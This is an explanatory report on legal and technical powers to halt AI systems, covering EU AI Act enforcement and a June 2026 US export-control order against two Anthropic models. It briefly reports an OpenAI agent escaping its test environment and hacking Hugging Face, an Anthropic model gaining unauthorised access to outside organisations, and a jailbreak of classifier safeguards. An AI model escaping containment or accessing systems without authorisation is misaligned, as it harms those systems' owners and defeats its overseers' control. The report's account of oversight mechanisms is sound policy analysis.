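# Government Powers to Halt or Withdraw AI Systems in an Emergency

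## What does a government stop when it halts an AI system?

Governments have long had the power to ground aircraft, close unsafe plants and take dangerous products off the market. They have recently begun to use such powers against artificial intelligence (AI), often under laws written for other purposes. A halt order is any binding government order to stop, suspend, restrict or withdraw an AI system, its training or its computing supply. Perez, a legal scholar, found in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that no AI-specific law in the United States lets an official halt a system that is already running. The US government relied on export controls when it acted against two models from the developer Anthropic in June 2026. The European Union, China, South Korea and Vietnam do have AI laws with halting powers, but most of these powers apply to a service or to a product's availability on the market.

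The effect of a halt order depends on which part of the system it applies to. *Article 3* of the European Union's 2024 AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as content, recommendations or decisions. A chatbot or similar system is built around a model, which consists largely of billions of learned numbers called weights. The developer produces the weights in a training run, stores them as a file and loads copies onto servers. The servers run the model to answer users' requests, which is called inference. Both training and inference need compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity.

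### Where an order can take effect

The developer controls the training run, but shares that control with a cloud company if it rents chips. An order to stop training prevents the developer from finishing a new model but does not affect existing models. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats training, inference and post-training (further training that adapts a model after its main training run) as separate targets for restriction, and notes that limits on training become less relevant once someone has trained a dangerous system. Legal definitions can also exclude the training stage. The AI Act's category of "general-purpose AI model" covers models that can do many different tasks and fit into many systems, but excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

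Control over the stored weights is less clear-cut, because anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model. Often only the developer and its cloud hosts have both, but some developers license weights to other firms. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model (one of the most capable general models of its time), adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on leased machines. The licence gives the developer no operational control over the adapted system, so an order to the developer would not stop it. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so the holders could be anywhere. A model can be stopped without destroying the file, which investigators may need afterwards. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill that Congress has not passed, would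 require a company under a shutdown order to preserve the weights.

When people speak of switching an AI off, most mean stopping inference. The developer or the server operator can do this, and the model then stops responding to everyone those servers supply. The weights survive, and other servers can load them. An AI agent is harder to stop because it joins a model to a program that acts on the model's output, for example by sending an email or placing an order, and that program often runs on another firm's machines. Perez points out that if the model stops, the program keeps running with instructions it has already received. Stopping the program instead leaves the model available to everyone else. Stopping either one does not reverse a payment or restore a deleted record.

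Cutting off user access is a narrower measure. The developer can close accounts or revoke the digital keys that other companies' software uses to call the model, and a cloud company that resells the model can do the same for its own customers. LBC reported that during the June 2026 episode, Amazon's cloud unit said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", while Anthropic's other models stayed available. Cutting access leaves the model intact and ready to run, and the developer's staff may still be able to use it.

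Internet providers, the exchanges where networks meet, and the firms that rent out space in data centres each control part of an AI system's network connection. A government can order them to disconnect the system, which isolates it but leaves its machines running. According to Colgan and colleagues, a complete disconnection would mean reaching every private party that controls a path, and missing a single path could defeat it.

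Chip makers, data centre operators and electricity utilities are among those who control compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would halt training above a set amount of computation by controlling chip production, distribution and access. A developer can keep using the chips it already has when new ones are withheld. Cutting the electricity does affect those chips, but Colgan and colleagues describe two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. They also observe that running a model takes far less compute than training it, so the facilities that could run a given model are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than those that could have trained it.

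This division of control makes the order harder to draft. Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, call the party with technical control over a given stop the "intervention owner" and warn that this party may not be the developer. An official therefore has to know where the incident comes from, who can interrupt it and which interruption would do the least damage. The scale of the interruption matters as much as where it is made, since a network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Perez examined forty AI-governance instruments, including statutes, technical standards and company policies, and found none in force that covers the servers on which a deployment runs, the processors beneath them or the power supply.

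### Recall, withdrawal, suspension and restriction

An order to halt an AI system may require withdrawal or recall. Withdrawal stops further supply of the system, but those who already have it may keep it. Recall takes the system back from those who already use it, or disables it for them. The EU AI Act defines the terms in much the same way. Under the Act, withdrawal covers measures to prevent a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall covers measures to return, remove from service or disable a system that deployers already have. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use.

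China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services provide for withdrawal by requiring app stores to refuse or delist an offending app. Delisting by itself does not remove the app from phones that already have it. California's AI Transparency Act comes close to requiring a recall. If a provider knows that a licensee has altered its system so that it can no longer include a required disclosure about the origin of its content, the provider must revoke the licence within ninety-six hours. The licensee must then stop using the system. As Perez notes, the state's Attorney General can sue to compel this, but the system keeps running wherever else the provider has licensed it.

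A suspension is a temporary stop that ends when the operator meets stated conditions or a deadline passes. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, lets state agencies require a temporary suspension after a serious incident. A restriction lets the system keep running but limits, for example, who uses it, what it does or how much computing power it receives. The June 2026 order was written as a restriction because it barred only foreign nationals. Yet the company shut off all customers to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). A restriction can also be temporary. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates the order from 12 June to its termination on 30 June.

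The terms "withdrawal" and "recall" come from the law of physical products, and they fit a hosted chatbot awkwardly because its users don't hold a copy. Closing the chatbot to new customers resembles a withdrawal, and cutting off existing accounts resembles a recall, though the company might do both with a single change to its servers. The distinction is very clear for open weights, because a developer can withdraw them by taking down the download page but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

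### Halting powers, shutdown duties and prior approval

People often use the phrase "AI kill switch" for both a public authority's power to order a halt and a company's duty to build a shutdown mechanism. The duty requires a company to be able to stop its system, but may leave the decision to stop entirely with that company. The AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure, but Perez finds that no public authority may press the button. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to maintain the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model, its training and the derivatives under their control. The AI Kill Switch Act would impose a similar duty and, in a separate subsection, let the Secretary of Homeland Security order companies to act.

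Requiring approval before release keeps a model off the market until an authority agrees, but does not necessarily give that authority any power over the model afterwards. A US executive order of June 2026 directed officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government early access to frontier models, and stated that it did not authorise mandatory preclearance. Later that month, OpenAI delayed a model under protest at the government's request, under voluntary agreements. Such a request is not a halt order, however much pressure accompanies it.

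Few binding rules cover stopping an AI system. Of the forty instruments in Perez's survey, seven contain a binding power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, or a requirement to build in the capacity for one. The count leaves out general enforcement remedies and older laws on particular activities, such as vehicle codes, so it is a better measure of how little AI-specific law exists than of what a determined government could do.

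### Six features of a halting power

Powers from very different fields can be compared on six features: the trigger, the decision-maker, the addressee, the permitted measure, the timing of the hearing and the conditions for restart. South Korea's "emergency shutdown" provision, in its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, illustrates these features.

The trigger is the set of facts that an authority must establish before it may use the power. In Korea, it is the need to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. If the trigger is instead a breach of a rule, an authority may have to wait for proof of the breach even when the danger is plain. The decision-maker is the official or court that issues the order. Korea gives this role to the head of any central administrative agency, and Perez doubts whether a power spread this widely could work in an actual emergency.

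The addressee is the person or company that the order binds, and the permitted measure is what the order can require the addressee to do. A Korean agency, for example, can require a developer, provider or user to activate the emergency shutdown. A lawful order may still fail if the addressee controls only part of the system, so the addressee and the measure have to match the points of intervention described above.

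Laws differ on whether the recipient of an order can argue its case before the order takes effect or only afterwards. In Korea, the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to, so it can object before shutting the system down. US export control gives the recipient much less opportunity to object first. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is-informed" letter telling it that it now needs an export licence for a named item. The requirement applies at once, with no prior round of public notice and comment, as the legal publication Lawfare explains. Speed is valuable in an emergency, but it also means that an error takes effect before anyone can correct it.

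The conditions for restart are what the addressee must show or do before the system may run again. Perez found no instrument, including Korea's, that fully specifies when operation may resume. Without such conditions, a company cannot tell what repair would satisfy the authority, and a stop that officials meant to be short can become permanent.

### One chatbot and the orders that could reach it

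Suppose a US company runs a chatbot on rented servers in the United States and Canada, and people and businesses in Europe use it. The company has also published an older version as open weights. Officials then learn that both versions give usable help with cyberattacks. The table shows who could receive an order and what each order would miss. It covers practical reach, not whether a particular authority has the legal power to issue the order.

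| Addressee | What the order could require | What it would leave untouched |
|---|---|---|
| The US company | Stop inference for all users in both countries | Copies of the older version; the results of actions already taken |
| The company, or its authorised representative in the EU | Withdraw the chatbot from the EU market or recall it from European businesses | Service outside the EU; the weights; copies of the older version |
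| A European bank that uses the chatbot on its help desk | Suspend its own use | Every other user, including the bank's customers at home |
| The cloud host in the United States | Stop running the model on its machines | The servers in Canada; the company's ability to rent elsewhere |
| The cloud host in Canada | Stop running the model on its machines | The servers in the United States |
| European internet providers and app stores | Block the chatbot's address or delist its app | The running model; users who find another route |
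| The website that hosts the older weights | Remove the download | Copies that people already have; the current chatbot |
| The utility that supplies one data centre | Cut the electricity | Machines on backup power; the data centre in the other country |

The order to the company has by far the widest reach over the current chatbot, because the company can shut down its service in both countries from one office. The US government is therefore best placed to act, if it has the legal power. European authorities have power over the company's business in the EU and over anyone established there, such as an authorised representative, a firm or individual that the provider has formally mandated to carry out its obligations under the Act. According to Perez, Canada had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, so an order to the Canadian host would need some other legal basis.

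Removing the download for the older version would slow its spread, but no single recipient of an order can switch off the existing copies, and officials may not know who holds them. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a June 2026 commentary in Transformer, says an export control "only works on something that lives in one place". The same limit applies to most of the orders in the table. To stop both versions, officials would have to pursue everyone running the older one, in whatever country they were.

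## What can regulators order under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act gives regulators separate powers to halt AI systems and general-purpose AI models. The powers over systems come from EU product-safety law, and national regulators hold most of them. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can act against a model, which it does through its AI Office. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, made the AI Office the sole supervisor of many chatbots and postponed most duties on high-risk systems. It did not change the articles on national orders or on models.

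### Orders against a system that presents a risk

*Article 79*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, governs the national procedure. If a market surveillance authority, a public body that checks products on the EU market, has sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. The authority can issue orders under this article only if it also finds a breach.

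Once a market surveillance authority finds that an AI system breaks the Act, it must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system. "Operator" covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors, among others. The authority sets the deadline, which cannot exceed fifteen working days or any shorter period set by other EU product law. The operator must take corrective action on every affected system it has supplied anywhere in the EU.

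If the operator does not do enough in time, the authority must take provisional measures itself. It can prohibit or restrict supply on its national market, or withdraw or recall the system there. It must then notify the Commission and the other member states, describing the breach, the risk, the duration of the measures and the operator's arguments. If neither the Commission nor another authority objects within three months of receiving the notification, the measure counts as justified. Authorities in the other member states must then restrict the system on their own markets.

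If there is an objection, the dispute goes to the Commission under Article 81 (reproduced by Springlex, an online edition of EU law). The Commission consults the government and the operator, and must decide within six months of the original notification. If it upholds the measure, every member state must restrict the system; otherwise, the country that acted must lift the measure. The periods for objecting and deciding are both much shorter when the breach concerns a practice the Act prohibits outright, such as harmful manipulation. The timeline below includes the operator's right to a hearing, which comes from a separate regulation.

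| Step | Ordinary breach | Prohibited practice |
|---|---|---|
| Authority evaluates the system | No deadline | No deadline |
| Operator responds before the order | At least 10 working days, unless the matter is urgent | The same |
| Operator corrects, withdraws or recalls | At most 15 working days | The same |
| Authority takes provisional national measures | When the operator's time has run out | The same |
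| Other authorities or the Commission object | Within 3 months of receiving the notification | Within 30 days |
| Commission decides, if there is an objection | Within 6 months of the notification | Within 60 days |

An authority that allows the minimum hearing and the full fifteen days needs about five weeks to get from its finding to a national measure. An uncontested measure takes roughly three more months to extend across the EU, and a contested one up to six. These figures exclude the evaluation, which could take longer than all the other steps combined.

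### Faster action under Regulation 2019/1020

Five weeks is too slow for an emergency. Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, provides faster routes, and Article 74 of the AI Act extends it to AI systems. Article 18 of that regulation gives an operator at least ten working days to respond before an authority takes a measure. The authority may act first if health, safety or another public interest protected by the law makes the matter too urgent to wait. It must then hear the operator as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

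Article 19 of Regulation 2019/1020 covers serious risk, meaning a risk whose likelihood and severity call for rapid intervention, even if the harm would come later. The authority must ensure that such a product is off the market, using withdrawal or recall if nothing else would remove the risk, and must notify the Commission immediately. Unlike Article 79 of the AI Act, Article 19 does not expressly require a breach, so it might cover a dangerous AI system whose provider had broken no rule. An operator could reasonably reply that Article 79 applies instead, because Regulation 2019/1020 gives way where a product law has more specific rules with the same objective, and Article 79 looks like such a rule.

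Article 16 of the regulation also lets an authority have a product destroyed or made inoperable. If a serious risk persists and nothing else works, Article 14 lets the authority have online content about the product removed, and restrict access to the website if the owner refuses.

### Misclassified systems and compliant but dangerous ones

The Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which are systems for listed sensitive purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring, and safety components of certain regulated products. A provider can avoid these duties by concluding that its system, though on the list, poses no significant risk. Springlex's *Article 80* covers cases where an authority doubts that conclusion. The authority reviews the classification and, if it disagrees, requires the provider to bring the system into compliance. If the provider fails to do so, the provisional measures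 and objection procedure of Article 79 apply. A provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules also faces a fine.

Article 82 allows an authority to act against a high-risk system that is dangerous, even if it meets every requirement. The authority must first evaluate the system and consult the national body that protects fundamental rights. It can then require "all appropriate measures" to remove the risk, within a period that it chooses. The Commission then reviews the measure, without a fixed deadline. The article covers only high-risk systems, which would usually exclude a general chatbot.

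Article 83 covers paperwork defects, such as a missing conformity mark or registration. An authority must first tell the provider to fix the defect. If the defect persists, the authority can restrict, withdraw or recall the system without showing that it is unsafe.

### When the AI Office replaces the national authority

Most of this national procedure would not apply to the US company's chatbot in the earlier example. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone enforces the Act against a system whose provider, or another firm in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The same applies to AI built into a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities keep their powers over several categories, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and over deployers outside the provider's group. A German authority could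 therefore order a bank to stop using the chatbot on its help desk, but it could not order the company to withdraw the chatbot from Germany.

The AI Office has the same powers over these systems as a market surveillance authority, including withdrawal and recall. Before it restricts a system on a country's market, it must notify that country's authority. Normally, it sends the operator its preliminary findings and the measures it is considering, gives the operator access to the file, and then issues a decision. The operator can instead offer commitments. If the Office accepts them, they become binding and the case closes, though the Office can reopen it if the operator breaks them or the facts change.

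An operator that disobeys an order risks both a fine and periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with annual turnover of €40 billion, the periodic payments could reach about €5.5 million a day.

The weak point is the handover between authorities. A national authority that sees the danger first has to ask the Office to step in, and the Office may take up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. Until the Office acts, the national authority cannot stop the provider under the AI Act, although a data protection authority might be able to under its own law.

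### Requests to withdraw a general-purpose AI model

Withdrawing a chatbot does not affect products that other firms have built on the same model. To reach those products through the model itself, the Commission has to act against the model's provider. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models, though national authorities can ask it to use that power. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

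The AI Office can evaluate a model under Article 92 after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It may do so when the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedure and lets evaluators ask for access to source code, model weights and the hosting infrastructure, up to the level the provider's own employees have. Evaluators can also have the provider turn off logging that would record what they do.

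*Article 93* allows the Commission to ask the provider, "where necessary and appropriate", to comply with its duties, to mitigate a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A request for mitigation depends on an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal and recall has no such condition. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law-firm publication, describes these measures as being for serious cases. That is surely how the Commission would use them, but the article does not limit them to such cases. As worded, it would let the Commission request a recall without evaluating the model, though the provider could still object that a milder measure would have been enough.

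The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests anything. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to mitigate that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

#### What a request binds a provider to do

A Commission request under Article 93 is in substance a halt order, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a requested measure. The fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €40 billion in turnover would risk €1.2 billion. A recital in Springlex's edition of the Act describes requests for withdrawal and recall as a means of enforcing providers' obligations.

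The Commission can enforce an order to withdraw a model only by fining the provider. Article 101 provides for no daily penalties, unlike the new rules for systems, and the rules for models don't let the Commission disconnect a provider's servers. A rich, determined company could therefore keep its model running for some time. If the company also runs a chatbot on the model, the AI Office would have more leverage if it ordered the chatbot's withdrawal and added daily penalties, but it would need to find that the chatbot itself breached the Act.

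#### How fast the Commission could act

The Commission does not have to hold the dialogue or carry out the evaluation before it requests a withdrawal. The ten-working-day hearing still applies, because Article 94 carries it over from Regulation 2019/1020, along with its exception for urgency. The Commission could therefore send a request within about two weeks in an ordinary case and much faster in an urgent one. A fine takes longer because the provider has at least 21 days to submit a reply of up to fifty pages to the Commission's preliminary findings.

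The implementing regulation contains a quicker route, in force since 10 August 2026. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, the Commission can formally order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. Nothing in the regulation prevents the Commission from issuing the order on the day it learns of the danger.

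The Commission's power to order interim measures under the regulation might not survive a legal challenge. The Commission adopted the regulation under Articles 92 and 101 of the Act, which allow it to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings. Neither article mentions interim measures, so a provider could argue that the Commission has given itself a power the legislature never granted. The Commission could reply that the Act already provides for withdrawal and for urgent action without a prior hearing, and that the regulation only combines them. The provider's argument seems stronger on the text, particularly because an interim order would bind at once, whereas a request under Article 93 is enforced through a later fine.

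The three routes compare as follows on the six features of a halting power.

| Feature | National order against a system | AI Office order against a system | Commission action against a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A risk and a breach of the Act | A breach of the Act | Necessity; for interim measures, urgency and an apparent breach |
| Decision-maker | Market surveillance authority | AI Office | Commission |
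| Addressee | Any operator under national supervision | The provider, or a deployer in the same group | The model's provider |
| Permitted measure | Correction, withdrawal, recall, national ban or restriction | Correction, withdrawal, recall, ban or restriction, with daily penalties | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal, recall; interim ban on supply |
| Hearing | Before the order, or afterwards if urgent | Before the order, or afterwards if urgent | Before the request, or afterwards if urgent |
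| Restart | Compliance, but no set procedure for lifting the order | Compliance or binding commitments | Binding commitments can end a case; no stated conditions for ending an interim ban |

### What the Act does not reach

Article 2 excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. It also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Article 76 allows an authority to suspend or end real-world tests of high-risk systems. Otherwise, regulators have no clear power under the Act to stop a training run or a laboratory experiment. Providers do have some duties during development. According to the European Commission, they must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

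Two incidents in the summer of 2026 raised the question of whether the Act applies during development and testing. An OpenAI agent left its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but said that it becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

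Scannell's reading is closer to the Act's wording. A model reaches the market when somebody supplies it in the course of business, and nobody supplied the escaped agent to Hugging Face. The Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better, since an agent that breaks into European computers does the same damage whether or not it is on sale. But even under that reading, the Commission could step in only after the escape.

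The postponement of the high-risk rules creates a larger gap for now. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the listed sensitive purposes, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus postponed both the classification rules and the duties, so until then authorities can use Articles 80, 82 and 83 in almost no cases. For example, an authority cannot yet order the withdrawal of a hiring tool for failing the accuracy or oversight requirements for high-risk systems.

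A high-risk system already on the market when the Act's high-risk rules start to apply stays exempt unless its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same type and model, so a provider that first sold a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Providers of general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

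Authorities can already enforce the transparency duties and the bans on prohibited practices. Since 2 December 2026, the bans have covered AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Such a system is banned if producing this material is its purpose, or a foreseeable result that the provider has not adequately guarded against. The short deadlines of 30 and 60 days apply to these systems, so a national withdrawal order could take effect across the EU sooner here than in any other area.

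### Authorities and enforcement by December 2026

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. Denmark and Italy passed laws that year naming theirs, but others fell behind. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council cited delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, but did not list the countries responsible. A designated authority also needs technical staff before it can evaluate an AI system under Article 79, so probably fewer countries could act quickly than have designated an authority.

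The AI Office is operating but small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Commission's enforcement. The amended Act entitles the Office to adequate resources, subject to the EU's budget procedure.

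The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for when these are not enough. It took its first formal step on 24 August 2026, when its AI Office sent information requests to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Constantin (2026) adds in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Euronews named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and reported that the Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient.

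No request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model had become public by early December 2026. A national order against a smaller system is harder to rule out, because Article 79 requires an authority to notify the Commission and other governments but not the public. The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives some idea of how quickly it is likely to act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the largest platforms' duties began in August 2023 and that the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months. None of its early cases produced a fine in the first year.

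## How did the US government take two frontier models offline in June 2026?

Unlike the European Commission, the US government has already taken frontier models offline. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used a single letter to restrict both models under export control law, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer that evening. Commerce eased the restriction for selected users of Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted it on 30 June. General access returned on 1 July.

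### The order of 12 June

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model. Fable 5, the version for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block harmful requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Anyone who fully defeated Fable 5's safeguards would therefore gain hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for those partners.

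Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of these safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national anywhere access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were needed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

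An order about foreign nationals led to a worldwide halt because it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A user's internet address gives a rough location but not citizenship, and the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. With a few weeks' notice, the company might have verified some customers and kept serving them. An order limited to users in particular countries would also have been easier to follow, though some users would have disguised their location.

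The shutdown also cut off people working on defence. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access while evaluating the two systems, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that barring foreign staff from a model could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair it.

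### Two accounts of the safeguard failure

The administration maintains that Anthropic kept a dangerous product on the market. According to Rozenshtein's summary, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the weakness or pull the model. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the order as a reluctant last resort.

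Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, defended the order before a House committee. When a member asked about a press report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler would not confirm or deny it. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

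Anthropic described a much smaller problem. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the evening of the order, the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and several less capable ones, including models from OpenAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. The company argued that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the government's standard to every developer would halt nearly all new frontier releases.

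The public evidence favours Anthropic on how serious the finding was. The company named the models that could do the same thing, while the government has not published its evaluation. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. However, a minor jailbreak can be a sign that a worse one is possible. Officials who knew that the two products shared a model had reason to ask what else the method might make it do, and Anthropic's comparison covered only the results in Amazon's report.

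The allegation that Anthropic refused an earlier request to fix or withdraw Fable 5 is harder to judge, because neither the company's statement of 12 June nor its account of 30 June mentions such a request. If officials did make one and Anthropic refused, the order was less abrupt than it looked.

Some observers suspected that the June order was retaliation against Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year. A federal judge struck down that label in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. But two weeks after the order, the government also asked OpenAI to limit a release, which suggests that officials' concern about cyber capabilities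 went beyond one company.

### How Anthropic regained access

Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law-firm briefing, adds that the approved users were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, the public version, which stayed offline. Commerce therefore released Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, first, to approved users.

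Fable 5 returned after Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to an older model.

Anthropic made four commitments to the government when it announced Fable 5's return:

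- Government partners will get expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and can test the safeguards before a broad release.
- The company will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, notify officials and share its new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will provide dedicated teams and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary standard for the industry.

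Anthropic presented these as a mix of existing cooperation and new proposals, so it is unclear which, if any, Commerce required. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Lutnick's letter of 26 June did mention a commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards for security assessments.

*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Lutnick confirmed the change of 30 June on X. Anthropic said that the government had lifted the controls on both models, but S&P Global called the reversal partial. The difference may be due to Mythos 5, because Anthropic no longer needed a licence but was still coordinating with the government on 30 June about giving more partners access.

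### The export control law behind the order

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited one provision of the Act and one of the regulations.

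The Act's provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The regulations' provision, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports. To do so, BIS must find an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China and Russia.

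BIS gives this notice in an is-informed letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They usually concern dealings with particular customers, and Commerce often follows them with public rules. The letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreign national in the world.

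That breadth is hard to reconcile with section 744.22, which deals with military intelligence in certain countries, because the order applied equally to a Canadian programmer and a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support to a fear about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground. Section 4817 is probably the better basis for worldwide reach, though members of Congress soon raised a procedural dispute about it.

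The order applied to foreigners inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, giving controlled chip designs to a German engineer visiting a US laboratory counts as an export to Germany. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rule.

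### Does using a model "release" its technology?

A visiting engineer who receives chip designs has the technology itself, whereas a Fable 5 user receives answers to questions. Whether serving that user counts as an export depends on what Commerce was controlling. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities: the weights, the outputs and access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest to classify as technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on weights would therefore affect foreign employees who can access them, but not ordinary customers.

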